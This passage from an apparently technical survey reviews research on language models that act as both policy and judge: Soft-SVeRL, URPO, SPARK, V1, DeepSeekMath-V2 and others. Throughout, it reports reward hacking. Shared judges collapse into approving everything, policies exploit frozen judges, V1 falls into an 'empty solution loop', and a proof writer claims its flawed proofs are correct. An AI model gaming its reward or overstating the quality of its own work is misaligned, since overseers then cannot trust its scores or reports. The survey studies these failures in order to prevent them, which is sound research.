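Chen and colleagues compared methods after 500 policy updates. RACE averaged 73.0 percent on eight benchmarks. EvoLM, an earlier method that switches between the two roles every 50 steps, averaged 71.3 percent, and using fixed criteria from GPT-4.1 gave 71.0 percent. RACE updated the criteria 200 times, compared with 500 for EvoLM. The timing of the switches appears to matter, because RACE's average fell to 71.3 percent when the team replaced its switching rule with fixed 50-step phases. The baseline figures come from earlier reports, so small differences between methods are less certain.

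A frozen reward model that gives a single score produced the worst policy, at 63.5 percent. Yet that reward model scored 86.4 percent on RewardBench 2, a test of judging accuracy, while RACE's criteria and small judge scored 49.2 percent. As with Cooper, accuracy on a fixed test did not predict how reliable a reward would stay during training.

The benchmarks cover math, code, reasoning and factual knowledge, so they are weak evidence of how well the method works on the open-ended tasks for which Chen and colleagues propose it. During training, all eight answers scored at least 0.8 in about three quarters of the groups. The policy may have become very good by the judge's standards, or the criteria may have been too easy to satisfy. Without outside labels, RACE has no way to distinguish these two cases.

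The three systems also differ in what a developer could keep after training. Cooper's reward model needs a reference answer, so it can't judge solutions to problems without one. RL Tango's verifier works without a reference answer. It scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions, compared with 32.6 for a general-purpose model of the same size. RACE's policy can already write criteria, so a developer would only need to keep the small judge alongside it. But in their main tests, both RL Tango and RACE use the trained policy alone.

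## Soft-SVeRL: one network as both policy and judge

RACE's policy writes the criteria for grading its own answers, but a separate model applies them. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried several times to train a single GPT-2 network to both write and judge answers, with one output for the next token and another for the reward. They hoped that learning to write good answers would also improve the network's judgment, perhaps enough to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. A shared network could also save computation, because scoring an answer would not require running a second model.

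None of the attempts worked. The team had at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model, while the policy trained on 2 million answers, or about 33 for every label. To keep the network good at judging despite so many updates that trained it to write, the team had to repeat the labels many times, and the reward model overfitted.

Later developers have mostly avoided this shortage by producing judging examples automatically. But when the policy and judge share weights, every update to the policy also changes the judge. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), Dash, Clavier and colleagues at the AI company Cohere measured how much damage this can do and tested several safeguards.

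### A judge that approves everything

The policy was Command R7B, a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The team trained it on prompts with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. A judge answered these questions for each of the policy's responses, and the share of "yes" answers determined the reward. In the simplest version, three bullet points about Paris that include the word "travel" earn a reward of 2/3. The team then trained the policy on these rewards using GRPO, without a KL penalty.

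The researchers tested on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly. They could therefore compare the learned judge's rewards with a reliable measure of success, which most studies of open-ended tasks lack.

In one run, the same weights served as policy and judge, with no safeguards. IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent over 400 steps, while the measured reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", because the judge ends up approving nearly every answer on every question.

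A simplified example shows why a rising reward is no evidence of progress here. Suppose that every answer is either good or bad, and that the judge gives 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Let p be the share of good answers, a the chance that the judge approves a good answer, and b the chance that it approves a bad one. The average measured reward is

p·a + (1 − p)·b

| | p | a | b | Measured reward |
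|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| The policy writes better answers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| The judge approves everything | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

With a separate, frozen judge, a and b stay fixed, so in this example the reward can rise only if the policy writes more good answers. With shared weights, training can also change a and b. At the start, moving one percentage point of probability from bad answers to good ones adds 0.006 to the reward, while making the judge one percentage point more likely to approve any answer adds 0.01. As a and b both approach 1, the difference between them shrinks to zero, and so does the reward gained by writing more good answers.

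The approval rates in the example are realistic. When Dash and colleagues tested a separate 20-billion-parameter verifier on the starting policy's answers, it approved 87 percent of the requirements that the answers met and 28 percent of those they didn't meet. Training with that verifier still raised IFEval accuracy by ten points. So a judge that approves more than a quarter of failures can be good enough to improve the policy, as long as training doesn't make the judge worse.

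The fall in accuracy to far below its starting point is harder to explain, because a judge that approves everything provides no information and might be expected only to stall training. One likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. If seven of eight answers earn the same reward and the eighth earns slightly less because of one stray "no", the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others 0.38, however small the difference. A nearly saturated judge can thus cause full-sized updates based on noise, and this run had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved.

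### Does the gradient pass through the judge?

The example shows that leniency pays, but a training algorithm doesn't necessarily pursue everything that would raise the reward. For shared weights θ, the gradient of the average reward has two parts:

∇E[r_θ(x, y)] = E[r_θ(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)] + E[∇r_θ(x, y)]

The first part makes high-scoring answers more probable. The second raises the scores of answers the policy already writes, which is the incentive for leniency. PPO and GRPO compute only the first part because they treat the reward as a fixed number. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, so raising every answer's score equally doesn't change the update.

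Soft-SVeRL computes its reward by counting sampled "yes" and "no" votes, so the gradient of the policy's reward does not pass through the judge. If the run without safeguards trained only the policy's answers, the judge must have become lenient as a side effect of that training. Dash and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to the shared objective, which improves whether the answers get better or the judge gets more lenient. They don't make clear whether the run also trained the judge's votes. If it rewarded those votes for producing a high score, training would have pushed the judge directly toward "yes".

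Research on image generators shows that side effects alone can damage a shared judge. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied models that both generate and interpret images. The model generated an image, and its reward depended on how strongly the same model favored "Yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt. They blocked any gradient through the reward. They did five runs with a judge that shared the generator's changing weights, and five with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge.

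They also tested both judges throughout training on a fixed set of good and bad images. The shared judge's ranking accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.63 (chance is 0.5), while the frozen judge's stayed at 0.81. In all five runs with the shared judge, the model's own scores ended up further from those of outside scorers than in any run with the frozen judge.

Freezing the judge prevented only part of the loss. Scores on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. Most of the loss therefore came from ordinary reward hacking, in which the generator learned to produce images that the judge had always overrated. The images still looked coherent but did not match the prompt, for example showing a van instead of a truck.

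The frozen judge also became outdated as the generator changed, and its correlation with the outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan tried retraining the judge on new images it had labeled itself, but this did not restore its accuracy, and each round helped less than the one before. The best correlation fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth.

Their remedy lets the judge change along with the generator for 250 steps and then freezes it. After that, three outside scorers rate about one image in 16. A version of the judge that keeps changing helps select those images. If it scores an image much higher than the frozen version does, drift has probably inflated the score, so the image is worth checking.

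| Source of the reward | GenEval score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.5 |
| Locked judge alone | 44.9 |
| Locked judge, with outside scores for 1 image in 16 | 54.4 |
| The same, with the drift-based choice of images and a denser reward | 60.2 |
| Outside model judges every image | 56.0 |

The full method's lead over the outside model isn't due only to its use of outside scores, because the denser reward also scores noisy versions of each image. Still, a small amount of independent evidence turned a loss into a gain. A KL penalty could not replace that evidence, because penalties weak enough to let the generator learn still let the outside scores fall, and stronger ones suppressed learning.

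The results may not transfer exactly to language models, because they come from images and a different training algorithm. But they make it plausible that Soft-SVeRL's judge drifted without any direct incentive, and suggest that part of its loss would have occurred even with a frozen judge.

### Soft-SVeRL's safeguards

Dash and colleagues kept training the shared network as a judge and added four safeguards:

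- **Labeled examples.** The network also practices judging on answers for which the correct verdict on a checklist question is known. It earns a reward when its verdict matches the label.
- **Replay.** It gets the same practice on the current policy's answers, with its own repeated votes as the labels. An answer counts as meeting a requirement if at least 75 percent of the votes are "yes" and as failing if at most 37.5 percent are. Training leaves out the cases in between.
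- **Repeated votes.** The judge answers each question three or eight times, and a requirement counts as met only if at least 75 percent of the votes are "yes".
- **A penalty on approvals.** If an answer fails any requirement by this standard, training makes the judge's "yes" votes on that answer less probable.

Repeated votes help a good deal if the judge's errors are independent. Suppose the judge approves 90 percent of the requirements an answer meets and 30 percent of those it doesn't. With three votes, all three must be "yes", so only 3 percent of unmet requirements pass, but only 73 percent of met ones do. With eight votes, six are enough, so 1 percent of unmet requirements pass and 96 percent of met ones do. In practice, a network that misunderstands a requirement will tend to make the same mistake every time, and more votes can't correct that.

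The penalty is crude because it applies even to the judge's correct approvals when the answer as a whole fails. For example, an answer that has three bullet points about Paris but uses the word "travel" fails one of three requirements, and the judge is penalized for correctly approving the other two. This may be why a strong penalty did worse than a weak one. Dash and colleagues also suspect that too large a penalty suppresses approvals that the policy needs to learn from.

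| Safeguards | IFEval accuracy after 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.9 |
| Labeled examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8 |
| Labeled examples, three votes, weak penalty | 75.6 |
| The same, plus replay | 76.3 |
| The same, with eight votes instead of three | 77.0 |

The best version improved on the starting policy by about three points. The differences between versions are small (0.7 points is about four of the 541 prompts), so the ranking of the safeguards is uncertain. These runs also lasted only 100 steps, compared with 400 for the run that collapsed. Dash and colleagues don't report a longer run with the safeguards, so the experiment doesn't establish that they prevent collapse over 400 steps. The paper lists longer training as future work.

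Training with separate verifiers did much better, reaching 84.2 percent with the 20-billion-parameter verifier and 85.0 percent with a 120-billion-parameter one. But both verifiers were much stronger models than the policy, and those runs lasted 500 steps, so the gap doesn't show how much sharing weights reduces performance.

A closer comparison used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. After 200 steps the policy scored 73.8 percent, almost exactly where it began, while the larger verifiers had brought it to 82.4 and 84.0 percent by then. Together with the collapse, this suggests that an untrained 7-billion-parameter judge gives too poor a signal for the policy to improve, and that letting the judge change makes the result worse. Soft-SVeRL did better than the frozen copy, but it also had labeled examples and up to eight votes per question instead of one. Nobody has published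 a comparison with a separate judge of the same size, given the same labels and votes, which might do better than the shared network.

Soft-SVeRL also relies on a stronger model for its checklists. With the 20-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy after 200 steps was 82.4 percent when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists and 75.1 percent when the starting policy wrote them. A system that wrote both its own checklists and its own verdicts would be vulnerable to errors in both.

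Sharing one network saves memory, because training doesn't need a second model for judging, but the judging still takes a lot of computation. With eight answers per prompt, six questions per checklist and eight votes per question, the network makes 384 judgments per prompt. Each judgment is short, but the network has to process the prompt and the answer to make it.

### Self-rewarding models, URPO and Kimi K2

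In other systems, a model has rewarded its own answers for longer without a reported collapse. These systems differ mainly in the external evidence they use to ground the model's judgments. In all of them, the model judges by writing a verdict in response to a question, which should avoid the dependence on exact wording that weakens DPO's implicit rewards.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) popularized the approach in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 2 70B on human data, then trained it for two rounds on its own scores. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them, and DPO trained it to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Under the scoring prompt, reproduced in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), an answer can earn up to five points. The first is for relevance,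 the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements in a useful way.

Both the answers and the judgments improved over the two rounds. The final model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. The model scores all the answers before a round of training begins, so the judge can change only between rounds, which probably helped to keep it stable. Soft-SVeRL's judge, by contrast, changes at every step.

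The anchor is weak, however, because the model learned to judge from human-ranked answers before the first round, and no outside labels corrected its scores after that. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods do poorly on mathematics, where a convincing answer can easily be wrong. Later work described in *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's judgment may improve more slowly than its writing, until training levels off.

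URPO, from the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, uses outside evidence throughout training. It trains one network with GRPO on equal amounts of three kinds of data:

1. On math and code problems, a program checks the answers.
2. On preference data, the network reads several answers that people or other models have already ranked, and writes a score for each. Its reward is the agreement between its ranking and the known one.
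3. On open-ended prompts, the network writes eight answers, then reads all eight together and scores them. These scores are the rewards for the answers.

The agreement in the second case is Kendall's τ, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are. If there are no ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

A perfect ranking earns 1 and a completely reversed one earns −1. Four answers form six pairs, so a ranking that puts one pair in the wrong order earns (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps, so that the network learns to judge before its judgments affect the policy.

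Equal amounts of data avoid the imbalance that made Ziegler's team's attempt fail. Scoring the eight answers together may also help prevent the judge from collapsing into always saying yes. A yes-or-no judge that becomes lenient eventually gives every answer the same score, whereas one that compares answers can raise all its scores and still rank them correctly. GRPO ignores a rise shared by all the answers.

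URPO did better than GRPO with a separate generative reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and GRPO scored 42.2. On six math benchmarks, URPO averaged 35.7 percent and GRPO averaged 32.7. URPO's lead on AlpacaEval ranged from 2.5 to 5.3 points across four starting models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In math, two of the four comparisons were nearly tied. URPO needed a capable starting model. Training the original Llama 3.1 8B was unstable and failed, so the team used a version with extra training on reasoning data.

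The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights, because URPO's judge trained on math and code problems as well as preferences, while the separate reward model trained only on preferences. The shared policy also benefited from preference data that the ordinary policy never trained on.

Lu and colleagues report that their network became a better judge than the reward model it replaced, scoring 85.2 on RewardBench against 83.6. But the 85.2 comes from a run without open-ended prompts, in which the network never rewarded its own answers, and that run scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval. A fairer example is a run with preference data and open-ended prompts but no math or code, which scored 84.7 on RewardBench and 43.1 on AlpacaEval. In that run, the network still judged better than the reward model while rewarding its own answers.

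Trained without the preference data, the model scored only 62.4 on RewardBench, compared with 57.2 for the untrained base model. Training on checked math and code answers and the model's own scores was not enough to make it a good judge of general answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model needs outside preferences to develop reliable judgment.

Kimi K2's developers used a similar combination in a much larger model. When no program can check the model's answers, its own critiques of them become rewards. According to the model's technical report, training also keeps updating this critic on answers to checkable problems. The developers hope that what it learns there will carry over to its judgments of tasks such as writing. URPO's result without preference data is a reason for caution, although a much larger model that has already learned from preferences may transfer its judgment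 better.

### SPARK: a judge that doesn't set the reward

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the incentive for leniency by taking the policy's rewards from a rule-based checker, never from the judge's verdicts. It then reuses the checked answers to also train the same network to judge whether an answer is correct, choose the better of two answers, and correct a wrong one.

Like Cooper, SPARK gets its labels from a program, with no extra human labor. Each checked answer can become a judging example, so labels are no longer scarce, as they were in 2019. If the judge became too lenient, the policy's reward would not change.

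Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe a feedback loop in which better judgments improve the updates to the policy, and the updated policy produces better answers to learn from. Better judgments can't improve the updates through the reward, because the checker sets the reward. If practice in judging improves the policy, it must do so through the shared weights, much as Ziegler's team had hoped.

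The table compares SPARK with GRPO alone on two models, one that works with images and text and one that works with text only. The figures are percentages averaged over several benchmarks.

| Model and training | Math | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text, 7 billion: before training | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| GRPO alone | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 |
| Text only, 7 billion: before training | 51.2 | 45.3 |
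| GRPO alone | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| SPARK | 56.6 | 57.3 |

SPARK's advertised gain of 9.7 points in math for the image model is relative to the model before training. The gain over GRPO alone is 3.6 points. Part of this may come from an extra step at inference, in which the network checks its answer and revises it if it finds a mistake. Giving the GRPO model the same step raised its math score to 56.6, which is 2.2 points below SPARK's. The untrained model often misjudged its own answers, so the step lowered its score from 49.1 to 39.9.

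The improvement in judging is clearer, especially for the text model. All the judging examples came from math problems, but the benchmarks also cover other subjects, so some of the skill transferred.

| System | Outside evidence for the judgments | Do the judge's scores reward the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Human-ranked answers, before the first round | Yes |
| URPO | Ranked answers and checked problems, throughout training | Yes, on open-ended prompts |
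| Kimi K2 | Answers to checkable problems | Yes, on open-ended prompts |
| Soft-SVeRL | Labeled verdicts on checklist questions | Yes |
| SPARK | Checked final answers | No |

### When the extra training harms the policy

A judge that doesn't set the reward can still affect the policy through the shared weights. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) adapted SPARK to programming with a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 311 short Python problems, using unit tests to calculate the reward, and compared the result with GRPO alone. They tested both on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems.

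With the SPARK-style training, the share of training solutions that passed rose from 59 percent in the first iteration to 70 percent in the sixth, but accuracy on HumanEval fell from 79.6 percent before training to 77.4 percent at the end. GRPO alone peaked at 81.6 percent in its fourth iteration and returned to 79.6 percent in its fifth. The unit tests provided the reward in both cases, so a lenient judge can't explain the difference.

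After five iterations, the policy's KL divergence from the original model was also about 34 times as large as with GRPO alone, even though the KL penalty was stronger. The average length of its solutions during training fell from 185 tokens in the first iteration to 86 in the sixth. Batjargal and Tomuro suspect that the added tasks pulled the network away from its usual way of writing code. One of those tasks, choosing between two programs, takes a single token rather than a whole program.

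This is only weak evidence against teaching a policy to judge. The researchers turned off the task of judging single solutions and gave the task of choosing between two solutions a twentieth of the weight of the repair task. The extra training was therefore almost all code repair, and the model didn't get better at that either. It fixed 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end. The SPARK-style run also made more updates than the run with GRPO alone. Each method had only one run, and the researchers point out that differences of two to four points on HumanEval are only a handful of problems. The growing KL divergence is more convincing than the drop in accuracy.

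Batjargal and Tomuro trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights equal to about 1 percent of the model's parameters, and left the original weights frozen. As a compromise between one network and two, they propose training separate adapters for writing and judging on the same frozen model. This would keep nearly all the memory savings of a shared network, and updates to the policy would no longer change the judge. They know of no test of this design for code generation.

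## V1 and DeepSeekMath-V2: trained to judge and still judging at inference

Most systems that train a judge along with the policy stop using the judge when training ends. V1, from a team mostly at UC Berkeley, and DeepSeekMath-V2, from DeepSeek, keep using it at inference. Each trains one network both to solve problems and to judge solutions. V1 compares its own programs and returns the one it judges best. DeepSeekMath-V2 checks its own proofs for errors and tries to fix any it finds.

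### V1: learning to solve and to compare

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on 24,000 programming problems with unit tests. At each training step, the network writes four solutions to a problem, and the tests show which ones are correct. The same network then reads the solutions in pairs and rates the correctness of each from 1 to 10. The training objective adds the two tasks together:

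J = J_solve + λ J_compare

The team set λ to 1. J_solve is a version of the GRPO objective, with a reward of 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. J_compare uses ratings rescaled to a number v between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for a rating is 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y and 0 otherwise, and the reward for a comparison is the average over the pair. Rating a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.4 therefore gives a reward of 0.45.

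The 0.2 cutoff prevents "safe bet collapse", in which the judge rates everything 0.5, by giving that rating no reward. Without the cutoff, a rating of 0.5 would always earn 0.5. If the judge gives a solution a 70 percent chance of being correct, rating it 1 would earn 0.7 on average. Rating 0.5 therefore never earns more on average than choosing the likelier of 0 and 1, but it guarantees a reward to a judge that can't tell whether a solution is correct. In a related version that rated one solution at a time, omitting the cutoff also ruined the network's ability to solve problems.

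The policy can also collapse if the judge trains on pairs in which both solutions are wrong. Empty programs are the easiest to recognize as wrong, so the network earns high judging rewards when it writes them. Singh and colleagues call this the "empty solution loop". To prevent it, they train the judge on a pair only if at least one solution is correct, so a network that writes only incorrect programs earns no reward for writing or judging.

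The policy's own reward comes only from the unit tests, so nothing directly rewards it for writing bad programs. As with Soft-SVeRL's self-approving judge, the effect presumably works through the shared weights. One drawback of the rule is that hard problems provide little practice in judging. If each solution has a 10 percent chance of being correct, only 34 percent of groups of four contain a correct one.

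Both roles learn from the same fresh solutions because the policy's mistakes change as it improves, and the judge has to recognize the current ones. The tests have already labeled these solutions, so the judging data need no extra programs. Singh and colleagues also trained a version whose judging pairs all came from the original model's solutions, and it did worse on all three programming benchmarks. This result favors updating the judge on current answers. Cooper's experiments left open whether to do so.

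### Choosing a program by tournament

At inference, V1 usually writes 16 solutions to a problem. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgments, so the selection method uses only 16, 32 or 48. It first compares each solution with at least two others. Then, as in a Swiss chess tournament, it pairs solutions with similar records, because those comparisons are the most informative.

A solution's record is its weighted win rate. Each comparison's weight is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a minimum of 0.1. If a solution beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 7 to 6, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11, so its record is 0.86, compared with an unweighted win rate of 0.5.

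Comparison worked better than separate ratings even before any joint training. With a budget of 64 model calls, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 33 percent on the programming benchmarks when it rated solutions one at a time, and 45 percent when it compared them. The first method can spend its calls on 32 solutions and 32 ratings, and the second on 16 solutions and 48 comparisons. (A comparison costs somewhat more than a rating, since the network has to read two programs.)

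Rating each solution separately often failed because the ratings were all high. On one problem, 12 of the 16 solutions got 10 out of 10, and the one selected was too slow for large inputs. Comparing it side by side with a faster program made the difference obvious.

The tournament also helped on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight candidate fixes for each bug and chose one without running any code. It fixed 33.3 percent of the bugs when it compared the candidates with each other, 28.3 percent when it rated them separately, and 26.3 percent when it always took the first one. Comparison can still fail, and in one case the model picked an elaborate fix that introduced new errors over a short one that worked.

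### What joint training adds to V1

Singh and colleagues had every version generate eight texts per problem during training. The baseline, which used ordinary reinforcement learning, generated eight solutions, while V1 generated four solutions and four comparisons. The table shows V1's lead in percentage points.

| Comparison | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
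| Single attempt, against ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.9 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Best of 16, against joint training with separate ratings | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

The first row is the best evidence for joint training, because neither policy uses extra computation at inference. V1 was trained on half as many solutions per problem and still wrote better programs. Sareen and colleagues had found that giving verification more weight made a GRPO policy worse at solving problems, but V1 showed no such decline. The benchmarks have only 131 to 279 problems each, so the two smaller gains are uncertain.

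In the second row, V1 made 32 comparisons per problem while the competing method made 16 ratings, so some of the gap may come from extra computation. A more controlled test used the ordinary policy in the same tournament, with the same number of comparisons. V1 still led on all three benchmarks, by 3.6 points on one. Joint training therefore adds a few points, and the full method takes 48 calls per problem at inference instead of one.

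V1 needs only one set of weights, both during training and at inference. But the paper doesn't compare it with a separate judge of the same size, so the results don't show whether sharing weights helped or hurt.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier trained on experts' grades

Unit tests can label code as correct or incorrect, but no program can reliably check a proof written in ordinary language, and a correct final answer may rest on bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore started from human grades in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had a DeepSeek model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

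The verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws in the proof and scores it. It was trained by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the criticisms are true. A verifier could give a bad proof the right score of 0, invent the errors it lists, and still receive the full reward. So the mathematicians also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the team used those grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed errors exist and justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

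The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its proof scores. Since the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these grades, some of the rise could be overoptimization. The team trained the resulting verifier to check both proofs and criticisms of proofs.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The verifier next served as the reward model for a proof writer. When the proof writer had to grade its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and rewarded both:

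R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gave its own proof, and m is the meta-verifier's grade for the writer's self-assessment. The table is for the case m = 1.

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

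The writer always gets a higher reward for admitting that a proof is flawed than for claiming that the same proof is correct. A correct proof gets a higher reward than any honest failure, so the best strategy is to find and fix errors before finishing. Unlike in Soft-SVeRL, the writer can't raise its reward by praising its own proof, because the verifier assigns the scores.

### New labels from extra checking

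As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the mathematicians took longer to grade them. The team replaced this work with more computation. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks the claim several times, and a majority of the checks must confirm it. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score are confirmed, that score becomes the label. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets a 1. The team sends unclear cases to experts or drops them.

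This works because a verifier that finds a flaw in a fifth of its analyses will find it at least once in 16 independent analyses 97 percent of the time. The next verifier can then learn to find it in one attempt. But if the verifier never notices some kind of error, proofs that contain it get a label of 1, and training reinforces the verifier's tendency to miss it. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure produced all the labels. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figures.

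In each round, the team trained the verifier first, then trained a copy of it to write proofs. Because the verifier that scored those proofs was a separate network, updates to the writer could not make the scoring more lenient. For the next round, the team fine-tuned a single checkpoint to combine both abilities and trained the new verifier from there. At inference, the final proof writer alone writes and checks the proofs.

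### Sixty-four proofs and sixty-four checks

The simplest way to use DeepSeekMath-V2 is to generate one proof and accept it without revision. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high school league, its single proofs scored higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas tested. DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, which may have favored DeepSeek's model.

With moderate extra computation, the model can reread its proof and assessment and try again, making up to eight attempts. On the 31 problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist, proofs improved substantially with more attempts. The team ran 32 such sequences per problem, and the proof the model scored highest was much better than the average one. The verifier also graded these proofs.

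For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for 4,096 checks. For each of the 64 best proofs, it selects eight of the analyses from these checks, preferably ones that found flaws, and uses each analysis to write a revised proof, which makes 512 new proofs per round. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. If every new proof gets 64 checks, a problem that uses all 16 rounds takes about 8,000 proofs and half a million checks.

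Mathematicians graded the final proofs:

| Contest | Result with the full search |
|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. Shao and colleagues don't report scores for the same contests without the search, and they didn't run the search with a model that hadn't learned to verify, so we can't tell how much of the results came from joint training and how much from extra computation. The search depends on both, since half a million checks by an inaccurate verifier would be of little use.

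A search over thousands of proofs could also select for errors that the judge misses, as best-of-n does. If each check has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw, the flaw has a 53 percent chance of surviving 64 independent checks. The experts' grades suggest that errors rarely survived this way. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed every check, and on the other problems the model had usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

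DeepSeek later added a judge that can't be fooled in this way, the proof checker Lean. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that writes solutions in ordinary language, filters them by self-verification, and passes the remaining ones to an agent that turns them into formal proofs for Lean to check. It scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam. The learned judge's mistakes can waste effort, but they can't make a wrong proof count as correct.

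### Separating training from extra computation

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, measured the two effects separately. Their verifier reads a solution, accepts or rejects it, and explains what is wrong. The policy then revises the solution, for up to 20 rounds. The verifier and the policy started as the same 8-billion-parameter model but have separate weights after training.

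A model that can't find the flaw in a solution often can when it is also given a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan gave a copy of the verifier the reference solution, then trained the verifier to give the same feedback without it. They also rewarded the verifier for correct verdicts. They then froze the verifier and trained the policy inside the loop, rewarding it for correct final answers. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on two sets of hard math problems.

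| Training of the policy | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| In the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Extra computation at inference alone added 6.7 points to the ordinary policy's score. Training in the loop with its own feedback added 6.1 points to the first attempt, with no extra computation at inference. Together the two added 15.7 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps added nothing. The full loop is slow because it can take 41 sequential calls, although it ends as soon as the verifier accepts a solution.

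The verifier could be smaller than the policy. On the easier of the two sets, a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier brought the original 8-billion-parameter policy to 26.4 percent, compared with 27.4 percent for an 8-billion-parameter verifier.

Wu and Raghunathan also tried DeepSeek's idea of rewarding the verifier for the quality of its criticisms, using GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier, but it had little effect. This is only mild evidence against the idea, because DeepSeek's meta-verifier was trained on experts' grades and judged full proofs.

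The frozen verifier worked well for one round of training, but it might not have kept working over more rounds. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a method that keeps training both a policy and a verifier on the test problems. Freezing the verifier there lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks, and the frozen verifier's error rate rose as the policy changed.

In SPARK, Liu and colleagues also trained their image-and-text model with GRPO on judging alone. This raised its average score on math benchmarks by 4.6 points, compared with 6.1 for training on solving alone and 7.4 for training on both.

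If the policy learns enough of the judge's skill, running the judge at inference may no longer be worth the extra compute. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) describes training a model on contrasts between its correct and incorrect programs. With a single answer, the trained model was almost as accurate as the original model was when it wrote several programs and judged them.

### Agents that judge their own progress

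The clearest evidence from outside mathematics and programming comes from *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026), which tested a method called Self-Guide on agents doing simulated household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). In these tasks, an agent may take dozens of actions and learn only at the end whether it succeeded.

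Before each action, the model writes a short assessment of its progress and labels it positive, neutral or negative. It then reads this assessment when choosing the action. During part of training, the labels also add 0.1, 0 or −0.1 to the reward. The same weights produce the assessments and the actions.

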